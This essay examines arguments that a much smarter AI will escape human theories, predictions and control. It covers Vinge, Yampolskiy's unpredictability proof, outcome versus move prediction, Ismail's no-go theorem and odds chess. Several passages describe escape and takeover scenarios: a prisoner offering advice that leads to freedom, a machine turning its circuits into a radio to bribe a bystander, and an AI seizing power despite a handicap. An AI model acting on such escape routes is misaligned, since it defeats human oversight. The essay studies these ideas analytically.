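# Arguments from a cognitive gap: how to judge the claim that a smarter agent will escape our theories

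## The form of the argument and where it is used

An argument from a cognitive gap is an argument that a theory or limit will fail for an agent because the agent is much smarter than the people who stated it. Such arguments are common in writing about superintelligence, a system that far exceeds human ability across virtually all cognitive tasks. Writers use them to conclude that nobody can predict such a system, that nobody can infer its goals from human goals, or that the reasons decision theory gives for cooperating with people will not lead it to cooperate.

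A recent example comes from OpenAI, one of the companies building these systems. In *People must remain in control of the future*, posted on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes one of their reasons, that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". An aligned system pursues the goals its makers intended, which would normally be a good reason to expect them to control it. Altman and Brockman suggest that this reason could fail if the difference in ability is large enough.

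### The argument in premises

A cognitive gap is a large difference in problem-solving ability between two agents, here usually humans and a more capable AI. A framework is any stated theory, model, rule or limit that people use to describe or bound an agent's behaviour.

1. The agent is much more capable than we are.
2. The framework records our best understanding.
3. More capable agents find options that less capable ones did not foresee.
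4. So the framework will not hold for the agent.

In the OpenAI case, the framework is the expectation that an aligned system stays under human control. Altman and Brockman write "may", so their conclusion is weaker than line 4.

Most of the evidence for premise 3 is historical. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, quotes a short version of the historical argument: "The 10th century couldn't contain the 20th century". For example, a castle builder in the year 950 did not plan for aircraft. The passage adds that people in both centuries belonged to the same species. If people with the same brains could surpass their ancestors by so much, a better mind might go further still. But the later people's advantage came from a thousand years of accumulated knowledge, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about what extra intelligence adds.

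The fourth line does not follow from the first three. A chess program can find a move that no human foresaw, but its bishops still travel along diagonals. The conclusion follows only if the framework's validity depends on the ability of the people who stated it, a premise that users of the argument seldom make explicit.

This hidden premise is true for some frameworks. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, for example, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) asked readers to imagine themselves locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. The masters' security depends on a list of things that seem safe to accept from a prisoner, and the list can account only for dangers they have imagined.

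Other frameworks rest on proof. Euclid proved that there is no largest prime number. Tenth-century scholars knew the proof, and twentieth-century mathematicians, with newer methods, never found a largest prime. Euclid had to be clever enough to find a correct proof, but the result doesn't otherwise depend on how clever he was.

Vinge came close to stating the hidden premise in a 1998 reply to critics, where he suggested that some of what we take for "immutable barriers" may just be our own mistakes. That is very plausible, but the argument also requires a reason to think that the particular barrier under discussion is one of those mistakes.

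### Where the argument came from

Vinge first met the problem while writing fiction. After his story "Bookworm, Run!" he tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence, and the magazine editor John Campbell turned the story down. *Vinge's Law*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, quotes Vinge's recollection of the rejection letter, which began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author who wants to show how a much smarter character thinks would have to think that well too.

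Campbell's letter concerned one task, depicting a superior mind from the inside, but Vinge drew a much broader conclusion. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 piece in *Omni* as his first in print on the "Singularity", his name for the point at which technology produces minds greater than ours. His 1993 essay, written for a NASA symposium, describes it as a point where "our models must be discarded" and reports that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". But our inability to write a superhuman's inner monologue is no reason to discard, for example, our model of how much energy its computers need.

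In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson recounts inviting 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. Vinge observed that they most often criticised his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. Hanson had argued that a creature with a human level of cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He made a milder claim instead, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", though he said his intuition still favoured the strong version. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, replied that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable".

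The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later separated the narrow claim from the sweeping one. The narrow claim, Vinge's principle, is that one cannot predict exactly what a smarter agent will do in a rich domain. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by copying the predicted moves. A companion idea, Vingean uncertainty, is being less sure of a smarter agent's actions while being more sure of their outcome.

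Yudkowsky described the sweeping claim in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He attributed it to an "Event Horizon" school, with Vinge as its advocate, whose strong claim is that the future after smarter-than-human intelligence is "absolutely unpredictable". He placed himself in a different school, which expects a runaway process of self-improvement, and pointed out that the two schools' strong claims contradict each other. Forecasting the course of such a process means predicting the period that the Event Horizon school says cannot be predicted.

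### What people use it for

Yampolskiy argues that people cannot accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. Anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as a system that is by definition smarter than any person. On goals, Vinge writes that the "classical frame of good and evil" will not suit the world after the Singularity. The orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, is a separate claim with its own grounds. On cooperation, the argument is that game theory's reasons for keeping agreements apply among rough equals and will not persuade an agent that sees options its partners cannot.

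People with quite different expectations use this form of argument. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, is among the pessimists. In *Godfather of AI*, Egan reports Hinton's August 2026 remark that people will not keep control of smarter systems by "just outthinking them".

Optimists can apply the same reasoning to the limits that keep us from getting what we want. In his 1998 replies, Vinge recalled having suggested that after the Singularity, any goal that humans can state, and whose success they can objectively measure, would be attainable. He then conceded that one of the commentators, Michael Nielsen, had given good examples of clear goals that are not attainable. Vinge's 1993 essay gives another example, the statistician I. J. Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", that one should treat one's inferiors as one would wish one's superiors to treat oneself. Vinge found the rule's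 game-theoretic payoff hard to articulate, but saw in it a hint of an ethics for the new era. On that view, our failure to find a theoretical reason for kindness is weak evidence that a greater mind would find none.

Sceptics about forecasting use this form of argument to dismiss both hopes and fears. In an email thread titled *Re: The Singularity*, one participant could not see how "anyone who goes on two legs" could sensibly speculate about a superintelligence.

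All these people argue from the same premises, so their disagreement must come from assumptions that don't follow from the cognitive gap. Hinton's conclusion requires a view about what smarter systems will try to do, and Vinge's hope for kindness requires a different one.

### Terms for agents and limits

An agent is anything that selects actions according to their likely results: a person, a firm, a chess program. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability given the action:

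EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Suppose a courier can take the motorway, which takes 30 minutes with probability 0.8 and 90 minutes with probability 0.2, or a back road that always takes 45 minutes. If the courier loses one unit of utility per minute, the motorway has an expected utility of −(0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 90) = −42 and the back road −45, so the motorway is better. If utility is instead 1 for arriving within 60 minutes and 0 for arriving later, the motorway has an expected utility of 0.8 and the back road 1, so changing only the utility function makes the back road better.

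A cleverer courier might know a third road and take it. An observer who had listed only two would then predict the wrong route, although the courier still maximized expected utility. Premise 3 therefore gives us reason to doubt the observer's list of options, but not the rule for choosing among them. Whether every capable agent must follow that rule depends on the axioms behind it.

The limits that people invoke in these debates are of four kinds, and they differ in what supports them.

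A theorem is proved from stated conditions. For example, among any thirteen people, at least two have birthdays in the same month. However long a party host searches, they can't find thirteen guests who are an exception. An exception is possible only if the conditions change, for instance if the calendar has thirteen months.

A **conjecture** is a claim that people believe on good evidence but have not proved. A family that has tried every summer to fit the tent and both bicycles into the car, and failed, may conjecture that they do not fit. A better packer could prove the family wrong, but could also prove it right. Mathematicians had long believed the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and in November 2026 an AI-written solution proved it. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) mentions that solution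 among the causes of the current alarm. A cognitive gap is a reason to expect that someone will settle a conjecture, but by itself it gives no reason to expect the conjecture to be false.

A **physical law** is a regularity that observation and experiment support. For example, a refrigerator with its door open warms the kitchen, because it releases the heat it removes from the air, plus the heat from its motor, out the back. Physicists could be mistaken about a law or where it applies, but if they are right, ingenuity cannot get around it.

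A **modelling assumption** is a simplification adopted to make a problem manageable. A journey planner may assume that every passenger walks at five kilometres an hour, so a runner will catch trains that the planner shows as missed.

A binding constraint is a limit that holds for every agent meeting stated conditions, however capable. A parochial constraint seems general but depends on what the people who proposed it knew, could imagine or chose to assume. Theorems are binding wherever their conditions hold, and the journey planner's walking speed is plainly parochial. Conjectures and supposed physical laws are harder to classify, because a false one can look binding for centuries. The hidden premise is true of parochial constraints but not of binding ones, so whether an argument from a cognitive gap succeeds depends largely on which kind of constraint it is applied to.

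### Questions to put to any such argument

1. **What exactly does the arguer say will escape?** It may be the agent's next move, the result of its moves, its goals or its reasons for cooperating, and a case for one is not yet a case for the others. A participant in the email thread held that a posthuman whose actions he could predict would be no different from a wind-up toy. Hanson answered that there is "a vast region of predictability" between a wind-up toy and something incomprehensible.

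2. **How large is the gap, and what is it worth in this domain?** Vinge distinguished a mind that merely runs faster than ours from one of a different quality, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. The domain matters as well. At noughts and crosses a superintelligence can do no better than draw against a careful child.

3. **What kind of limit is at stake, and do its assumptions apply?** Yampolskiy quotes the example of making gold from lead: given what we know of chemistry, no agent, however clever, should manage it with "non-radioactive chemical reagents". The wording is careful. The limit covers chemistry, and an agent with a particle accelerator is outside it.

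4. **Can the weaker party check?** Someone who cannot solve a sudoku can still verify a finished grid in a minute or so. The OpenAI proposal depends on a possibility of this sort: according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the first capability threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

5. **Does the argument also defeat its user's own predictions?** At the conference where Hinton forecast that AI would have "more and more ability to escape control", he also said, as Egan reports, that "nobody really has a clue" what AI will be like in ten years. The two remarks are compatible if the first describes a trend and the second the details. A writer who holds that no human theory applies to a superintelligence has no such way out, and on predicting that it will destroy us, or save us, has to explain which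 theory the prediction came from.

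## Deciding what is said to be unpredictable: moves or outcomes

A chess fan who watches a grandmaster play a beginner usually can't predict the grandmaster's next move, but knows who will win. People who call a superintelligence unpredictable may mean its individual actions or their results. The case for unpredictability is much stronger for actions than for results.

### Why a weaker player cannot name the moves

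Vinge's principle is about moves. Nobody who plays chess worse than Deep Blue can predict all of its moves. Arbital limits the principle to domains too complicated for perfect play, which excludes noughts and crosses, and to predictors who work without a machine's help.

A reader of the Arbital entry objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's program on paper and so predict its moves exactly. That is right in theory, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. At one position a minute, a person would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its search. The entry's principle therefore applies to predictions that people reach by their own thinking, in time to use them.

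Deep Blue's programmers gave up the ability to predict its moves when they made it better at chess than they were. They still knew that it searched possible continuations and played the move it rated best for winning. Anyone who builds an agent more capable than they are, including an AI that designs its own successor, is in the same position. They have to approve the design without knowing exactly what the new agent will do.

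### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

It is not obvious what justifies a spectator in predicting the result of a game if they can't predict the moves. Yudkowsky raised this problem in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). A weak player tries to guess the next move of Garry Kasparov, the champion Deep Blue beat, and then of a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". The weak player can only look for the best move on the board, and so makes the same guess for both men. Believing that Kasparov is stronger doesn't change the weak player's prediction of any move, but it greatly changes their prediction of who would win a match.

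Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes the comparison exact with an imaginary program, RandomBlue. On every turn, the spectator assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random from those probabilities. The spectator's forecast of the next move is then the same for both programs, but the spectator expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

Forecasts of the moves can still be well calibrated. A commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises*, a companion essay, gives the usual test of calibration, which is that events to which a forecaster assigns X% should happen X% of the time. If there are twenty legal moves, a spectator who assigns 5% to each passes this test, because exactly one of the twenty will be played.

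Suppose that at ten points in a game the spectator sees two plausible moves, A and B. One is sound and the other loses, and the spectator cannot tell which is which. The spectator therefore gives each a probability of 1/2. Deep Blue can tell them apart and plays the sound move all ten times. RandomBlue in effect tosses a coin, and gets through all ten with probability (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand. For any one of these choices:

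P(Deep Blue plays A) = 1/2

P(RandomBlue plays A) = 1/2

P(Deep Blue plays A | A is sound) = 1

P(RandomBlue plays A | A is sound) = 1/2

A forecast of moves contains only the first two lines, while the result of the game depends on the last two.

This can happen only because the spectator lacks logical omniscience, which is knowledge of every consequence of what one already knows. The position and the rules of chess determine whether A is sound, and the spectator knows both but has not done the calculation. A logically omniscient spectator would give the sound move a probability of 1, and RandomBlue, drawing its moves from that forecast, would play it every time.

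Not every system has this feature. A reader's comment under *Belief in Intelligence* contrasts Kasparov with a pinball machine. Someone who knows the chance of the ball going left or right at each point can calculate where it is likely to end up, and there is nothing more to learn about what the machine is "trying" to do.

The two chess programs also call for opposite reactions to a surprising move. A spectator who sees Deep Blue play a move that looks poor should suspect that it is better than it looks, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

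### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy gives the claim about moves the form of a proof by contradiction. Set out line by line, it runs:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then the person can make the same decisions.
3. Then the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. So no person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.

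Line 2 holds only if the predictions arrive in time. Someone who works out next year what the system decided today has predicted nothing.

The step to line 3 needs another premise, that the person makes the predictions by unaided reasoning. A pupil who copies from the answers at the back of a textbook gives the same answers as the mathematician who wrote them, but is not as good at mathematics. Similarly, a person could run a second copy of the superintelligence's program on a faster computer, with the same inputs and the same random numbers, and read off each decision before the first copy reached it. That person would predict every decision without becoming any smarter. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding nontrivial questions about the behavior of every program, but running one particular program doesn't require one.

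The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds. Line 3 follows only if the person can predict all the decisions, since someone can predict a few easy ones without being very smart. Even a beginner can predict a brilliant chess player's move when the player's king is in check and only one move is legal. The contradiction therefore refutes only the ability to predict every decision, and the result is consistent with a person predicting 999 in every thousand.

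So the proof shows that unaided people cannot predict every decision of a superintelligence exactly and in time. Yampolskiy defines unpredictability similarly, as the inability to "precisely and consistently predict what specific actions" a system will take. He allows that people can do better than chance and can typically predict overall behaviour.

He still concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible, but this conclusion needs another premise. We can know that an agent will never do a certain thing without knowing what it will do instead. For example, a chess engine's programmers can prove that it makes only legal moves without knowing which one it will make next.

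Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, try to extend the limit from moves to outcomes. They argue that no intelligent system can know the outcome of its own deliberation with certainty until it has deliberated. If people had a fairly simple procedure for determining whether a system's behaviour will be safe, a sufficiently intelligent system could apply the procedure to itself and learn the answer before deliberating. They infer that no such procedure exists.

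They concede that probabilistic forecasts survive this argument, because people often make them about themselves. Without thinking it over, a person can be fairly sure they won't have ice cream for dinner. They would want such forecasts to have provable margins of error, which is reasonable when the stakes are so high, but they know of no way to provide these for generally intelligent systems. Even as an argument about certainty, though, the argument has a gap, because the chess engine could contain a proof that its next move will be legal before it begins to search. Knowing one property of a decision in advance is much easier than knowing the decision, and safety may depend on such a property.

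### Ruling actions out

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out when observers can rule out an action in a setting where they have never seen the agent. The paper assumes that the agent maximizes a known measure of utility and that it had correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the setting where it was observed. It calls an agent weakly predictable in a new setting if at least one decision is worse than another under every internal model of the agent that fits the observations.

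One of their examples is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In the data, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. All of these patients do well on treatment 1, and half do well on treatment 0. A hospital wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure.

The hospital can't rule out either choice, although it looks as though the AI will choose treatment 1. The observed 40% of patients contribute 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 to treatment 1's average advantage. The other 60% never had good blood pressure in the data, and nobody has seen what the AI expects to happen to them when they do. They could change the average by as much as 0.6 in either direction, so the AI's preference for treatment 1 lies somewhere between −0.4 and 0.8.

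Suppose instead that 90% of the patients had good blood pressure from the start and the success rates were the same. Treatment 1's known advantage would then be 0.45, and the unobserved patients could change it by at most 0.1. Treatment 1 would therefore be better by at least 0.35, so we could predict that a competent AI would not choose treatment 0.

A cognitive gap barely weakens this kind of prediction. A cleverer AI might invent a third treatment that no doctor had considered, which the hospital would fail to predict. But as long as treatment 1 is available, the AI still has no reason to choose treatment 0. The prediction would fail if the AI were incompetent, or if it were maximizing something other than the patients' success.

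### A no-go theorem about superhuman players

Knowing an agent's moves in advance is also central to a result in game theory. In *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence*, Ismail (2022) argues that four assumptions about a human and a machine cannot all be true, although any three can be true together. King's College London's *Study examines the framework guiding development and regulation of AI* (2024) reports that the journal *Mathematical Social Sciences* published the result.

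| Assumption | What it requires | If it is dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman Machine | The machine beats the human at some game, never loses to the human at any, and can earn at least the average human payoff in each | Nothing restricts how the machine plays, so the other three are consistent |
| Access to Machine's Strategy | The human knows the machine's strategy | The human responds to a guess, which may be wrong |
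| Rationality | The human makes the best reply to that strategy | The human may blunder and lose |
| Strategic Unpredictability | The machine cannot perfectly predict the human's strategy | The machine may foresee the human's choice and reply to it |

The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to continue or stop. The total payoff grows with each turn, and whoever stops gets more than the other. A player who expects the opponent to stop next turn does better by stopping now. Reasoning backwards from the last turn, two perfectly rational players would stop on the first turn and collect almost nothing. But in the experiments that Ismail draws on, people get at least 40% of the way through the game on average.

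A machine that stopped at once would earn less than the human average, so it would not be superhuman by Ismail's definition. The machine must therefore continue fairly often. A human who knows its strategy can then choose the most profitable moment to stop. The machine can't predict this choice, so the human finishes ahead. But a superhuman machine never loses to the human, so the assumptions contradict each other.

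The last step in the 2023 revision works when the human knows the turn on which the machine will stop. But a strategy in Ismail's sense can also be a set of probabilities, and then the human can score less than the machine. In a twenty-turn game, for example, the machine might continue until its last three turns and stop at each of those with probability 0.6. A human who knows this does best to continue until the last turn. The human can then expect about 16.3 points against the machine's 17.1 if the machine moves first, and 16.3 against 19.1 if the human moves first.

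The access assumption would close the gap only if it covered the machine's random choices, and hence its actual moves. With that much access, the human can always stop one turn before the machine does. But people facing a smarter agent do not normally know its moves in advance, so the theorem gives little reason to think a superhuman machine is impossible.

Ismail advises protecting the two assumptions that institutions can influence, by controlling access to certain human data and letting selected researchers examine superhuman machines. The first version, *Political economy of superhuman AI*, went further and proposed strictly regulating the digital "cloning" of human brains.

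### Strategies people miss and strategies they would not recognize

An agent is cognitively uncontainable if people cannot think of all the strategies it might use. In the weak form, people miss a strategy but would see that it works once someone showed it to them. In the strong form, they wouldn't see that it works even then, because it depends on facts they don't know.

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of someone in the eleventh century who wants a cooler house. That person might not have thought of running cold river water over the walls, but the idea would make sense once they heard it. But without a working machine or an explanation of the physics, nobody at the time could have told a drawing of an air conditioner from a drawing of a useless box.

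Weak uncontainability does not require a smarter agent. A program that is less capable than people overall may search a part of the problem that people seldom explore and find something nobody expected. Most anecdotes about surprising AI behavior fit this description, so a surprise is poor evidence of a large cognitive gap.

Whether to expect the strong form depends on the domain. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that it is likely in human psychology, because the subject is complicated, much of it is unknown, and people have already found ways to exploit it that were often surprising. He also quotes an opposing argument from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of other civilizations. If undiscovered physics allowed faster-than-light travel, the absence of visitors would be harder to explain. This is weak evidence, as the passage says, but it applies to agents of any intelligence.

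Strong uncontainability is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to make an agent safe by reviewing its plans, but less of a problem for anyone trying to predict outcomes. The eleventh-century observer who cannot understand the drawing may still correctly predict that a clever neighbour who badly wants a cool house will end up with one.

### Bostrom, Nielsen and the value of coarser questions

Yampolskiy quotes two of Vinge's critics from the 1998 discussion that Hanson organised who tried to say what would remain predictable. One of them, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents were competing, he expected economic rationality to make some of their behaviour predictable. He also thought that people could predict the broad shape of the future from the values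 of whoever builds the superintelligence, because an agent with great power will move the world towards what it values.

The last prediction is the most useful but also the least secure, because it assumes that the builders will give the system their own values. Bostrom said a serious mistake could prevent this. He also noted that people might know which value will prevail and still be unable to work out what arrangement of matter would maximize it.

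Michael Nielsen, a researcher in quantum computing, began by asking what "unpredictable" means. An event is predictable to some degree if there is reason to think some outcomes are more likely than others. For example, the result of the 1996 American presidential election was uncertain beforehand, but Bill Clinton was much more likely to win than Bob Dole. Nielsen thought predictions about a world dominated by AI might be much less reliable than ordinary ones but still useful, especially those that use physics to rule out possibilities such as faster-than-light signals. He was less hopeful about forecasting political and economic institutions, which people do badly even now.

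Both men replace a detailed question with a coarser one. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, studied mathematically how much this can help, using cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each containing 0 or 1, in which a fixed rule sets every cell's next value from its present value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. Some produce patterns so complicated that the physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed these rules are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method finds a later row faster than running the rule step by step.

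Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped cells into blocks, kept only a summary of each block, and looked for a new rule that would predict the summaries correctly. Rule 146, for instance, produces a seemingly random pattern. If we group its cells in threes and record a 1 only when all three contain 1, the summaries at every third step follow rule 128, under which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 the step before. Long runs of 1s then shrink from both ends and disappear, which anyone can predict without running rule 146.

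They found some coarse description for 240 of the 256 rules. They could not say whether the search failed on the other 16 for a deep reason or because their computers were too small. Even rule 110, which can carry out any computation and is provably irreducible, has a predictable coarse description, though a trivial one. It reflects the fact that the sequence 01010 never appears after the starting row. A system with unpredictable details can therefore have a predictable summary, but the summary may leave out whatever one wanted to know.

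Gases are a more familiar case. *Prediction* (2010) puts the number of air molecules in an office at about 10^25, each on a path that becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. The office manager can still predict the temperature after lunch. Unlike a gas, an intelligent agent might try to upset the forecast, so even a coarse forecast about an agent has to take into account what the agent is trying to do.

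### A rule for predicting outcomes

We can be confident that a smarter agent will bring about a particular outcome only if we know its goal, it is competent enough to achieve that goal, and it can steer the domain.

Suppose Deep Blue's programmers had secretly set it to lose as fast as possible. A spectator's forecasts of its moves might be no vaguer than before, but the forecast of a win would be wrong in almost every game, and even more often if the program improved. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore object that people cannot simply start from a known goal. They imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze. Once it is outside and has access to red paint, it starts painting the ground, because it has learned to prefer red floors. In their view, knowing the goal already means having predicted the behaviour. They are right that someone who assumes the goal has assumed most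 of the answer. How people might infer goals is a separate problem, but a forecast based on a goal is only as reliable as the evidence for that goal.

Knowing an agent's goal also lets us predict only what the goal covers. We can't tell from Deep Blue's aim of winning whether it will sacrifice its queen along the way. If the danger lies in the method, a correct forecast of the result gives little reassurance. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, calls this unpredictability of moves, which is one side of Vingean uncertainty, a fundamental challenge for alignment.

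An agent's goal hardly affects the outcome if the agent lacks the competence to achieve it. A beginner may want to win at chess as much as Kasparov does and still lose. How much competence an agent needs depends on its opponent. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but would lose to a chess program on a modern phone. Likewise, an agent far smarter than people may fail if it has to overcome another agent as capable as itself.

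In some domains, an agent cannot steer the outcome. A roulette wheel with 37 pockets pays 35 to 1 on a single number, so a player loses on average 1/37 of each stake, or 2.7%. If the wheel is fair and the player can only place bets, a superintelligence that strongly wants to win money will lose at the same rate as anyone else. It also has no better chance than anyone else of beating a careful opponent at noughts and crosses, provided it cannot act outside the game. Arbital warns that a machine that can turn its own circuits into a radio transmitter and reach the internet might offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the opponent. Anyone who predicts that a superintelligence will lose at roulette is therefore assuming that it cannot influence the wheel or the croupier.

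## Judging how large the gap is and what it is worth

An agent may be smarter than people because it reaches the same ideas sooner, or because it has ideas that people could never follow. People can ask for more time to keep up with a faster thinker, but extra time won't help them follow ideas that are beyond them. Either advantage may decide the result in one domain and make no difference in another, so anyone who relies on a cognitive gap has to say which kind it is and what advantage it gives in the domain in question.

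### Faster, or different in kind

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be explained. Part of his argument, from computer science, is that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory, and that a person with pencil and paper can follow the steps of any program. Deutsch adds that people gain knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses, a method that works on any subject. On this view, an AI can exceed us only in speed and memory, and we can use computers to increase our own.

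The step from following a program to understanding it is doubtful. The philosopher John Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese answering questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The answers are correct, but the person doesn't understand them. Someone who worked through a superintelligence's program by hand could be in the same position. Deutsch therefore needs the second part of the argument, about explanations, and the main evidence for it is the success of science. Human brains evolved to find food and mates, yet humans have explained why stars shine. That suggests human understanding reaches very far, but not that it has no limit.

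The philosopher Colin McGinn holds that human understanding has a limit. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand the theory. Monkeys are closed to the theory of electrons, for example, though nothing about electrons is supernatural. McGinn thinks that people are closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness. The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly separates problems, which people may be able to solve, from mysteries, which lie outside their biological capacities. For example, a rat can learn to run many mazes, but not one in which it has to turn at every prime-numbered junction.

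The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that a monkey can't even understand a question about electrons, whereas people can ask about consciousness and argue over possible answers. This weakens McGinn's example, but there could still be questions that no human can formulate. Nobody can give an example of one, so the evidence on both sides is indirect, and an argument from a cognitive gap that relies on closure relies on a conjecture.

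Many such arguments don't need closure. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind can do but much faster; collective superintelligence, made up of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing organisation; and quality superintelligence, which is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer. Only quality superintelligence could conflict with Deutsch's view. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. They estimate that effective compute, or computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by 10 billion, so for every copy of an AI that can run today, more copies could run than there are people. A very large gap could therefore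 open without any new kind of thinking.

An idea may also be explicable in principle and still take too long to follow. Suppose an AI's full explanation of a plan runs to a million pages. At a minute a page, a reader who works 2,000 hours a year would need more than eight years. A thousand readers could divide the pages and finish in about two days, but none of them would have followed the whole argument. If a decision is due on Friday, a framework that requires someone to understand the whole plan first will fail, whether Deutsch or McGinn is right. Their disagreement matters when people can postpone the decision, because eight years of reading would let someone understand the plan if Deutsch is right, but not if the plan depends on something people are closed to.

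### What a rating lead buys

Chess players measure gaps in ability with the Elo rating system. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. A player who leads an opponent by D rating points has an expected score per game of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a 400-point lead, the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. For an 800-point lead, it is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. The first 400 points raise the expected score from 0.5 to 0.91, and the next 400 add only 0.08.

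Ratings compare players only with each other, and the game limits how large a lead can become. At noughts and crosses, where careful players always draw, a superintelligence could earn a high rating by beating careless opponents, but it would only draw against a careful one.

Draughts, or checkers, is a much harder game with the same property. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that it is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The best human player, Marion Tinsley, had already come close to playing without mistakes. As world champion in 1992, he played Schaeffer's program Chinook and won four games, lost two and drew 33.

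*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), a post for the research group AI Impacts, gives two reasons why a task may leave little room to do better than humans. People may already do it almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or it may be so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. Nobody has solved chess, so nobody knows exactly how much room it leaves. Chess engine ratings can't settle this, because they don't compare anyone with a perfect player.

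### Chess with a piece missing

Handicap games, such as chess games in which the stronger side starts without one or more of its pieces, come closer. A perfect player with an extra queen would almost certainly never lose, so an engine that wins without its queen does so because its opponent makes mistakes. The largest handicap an engine can overcome therefore gives a minimum for how far its opponent falls short of perfect play.

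The team behind Leela Chess Zero, a free chess engine, has trained a version of it for handicap games. The team's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates the size of each handicap, counting a missing f-pawn as 1, a knight as about 3, a rook as 4 and a queen as 8.

In 2024 the engine played 18 games without a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes for each player and 10 seconds added per move. Leela Chess Zero (2024) reports that it won 14, drew two and lost two, which is 15 points out of 18, or 0.83 a game. By the Elo formula, the engine performed about 280 points above Lenderman even without the knight.

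The engine can beat weaker players even with larger handicaps. For many amateurs, especially in fast games, an extra queen doesn't make up for the difference in strength, according to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024). By March 2026 the team was testing how strong players would do against the engine with handicaps between a knight and a queen. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player with a Lichess blitz rating above 2500 to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games in which the engine gave up its queen for a knight. A challenge with a two-knight handicap followed.

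Part of the engine's advantage in these games comes from the mistakes people tend to make. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that creating and maintaining tension matters much more in odds games, and that the engine often has to accept an even worse position to get chances of winning. Against a perfect opponent, those risks would only make it lose sooner. Its advantage would therefore shrink if people stopped making those mistakes.

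An AI that tried to take power from people would also start with a handicap, since people control most of the world's resources. The odds games are evidence that ability can make up for a large material disadvantage, but not for every disadvantage. A grandmaster with an extra queen and time to think should still beat the engine. Chess also favours the engine, which has practised over millions of games under fixed rules with every piece in view, whereas an AI couldn't practise a takeover in that way.

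### Weaker players who beat Go programs

In Go, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A may still usually lose to C, although a single rating for each player implies that A will usually win. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to defeat the Go program KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, but human amateurs could easily beat the new program.

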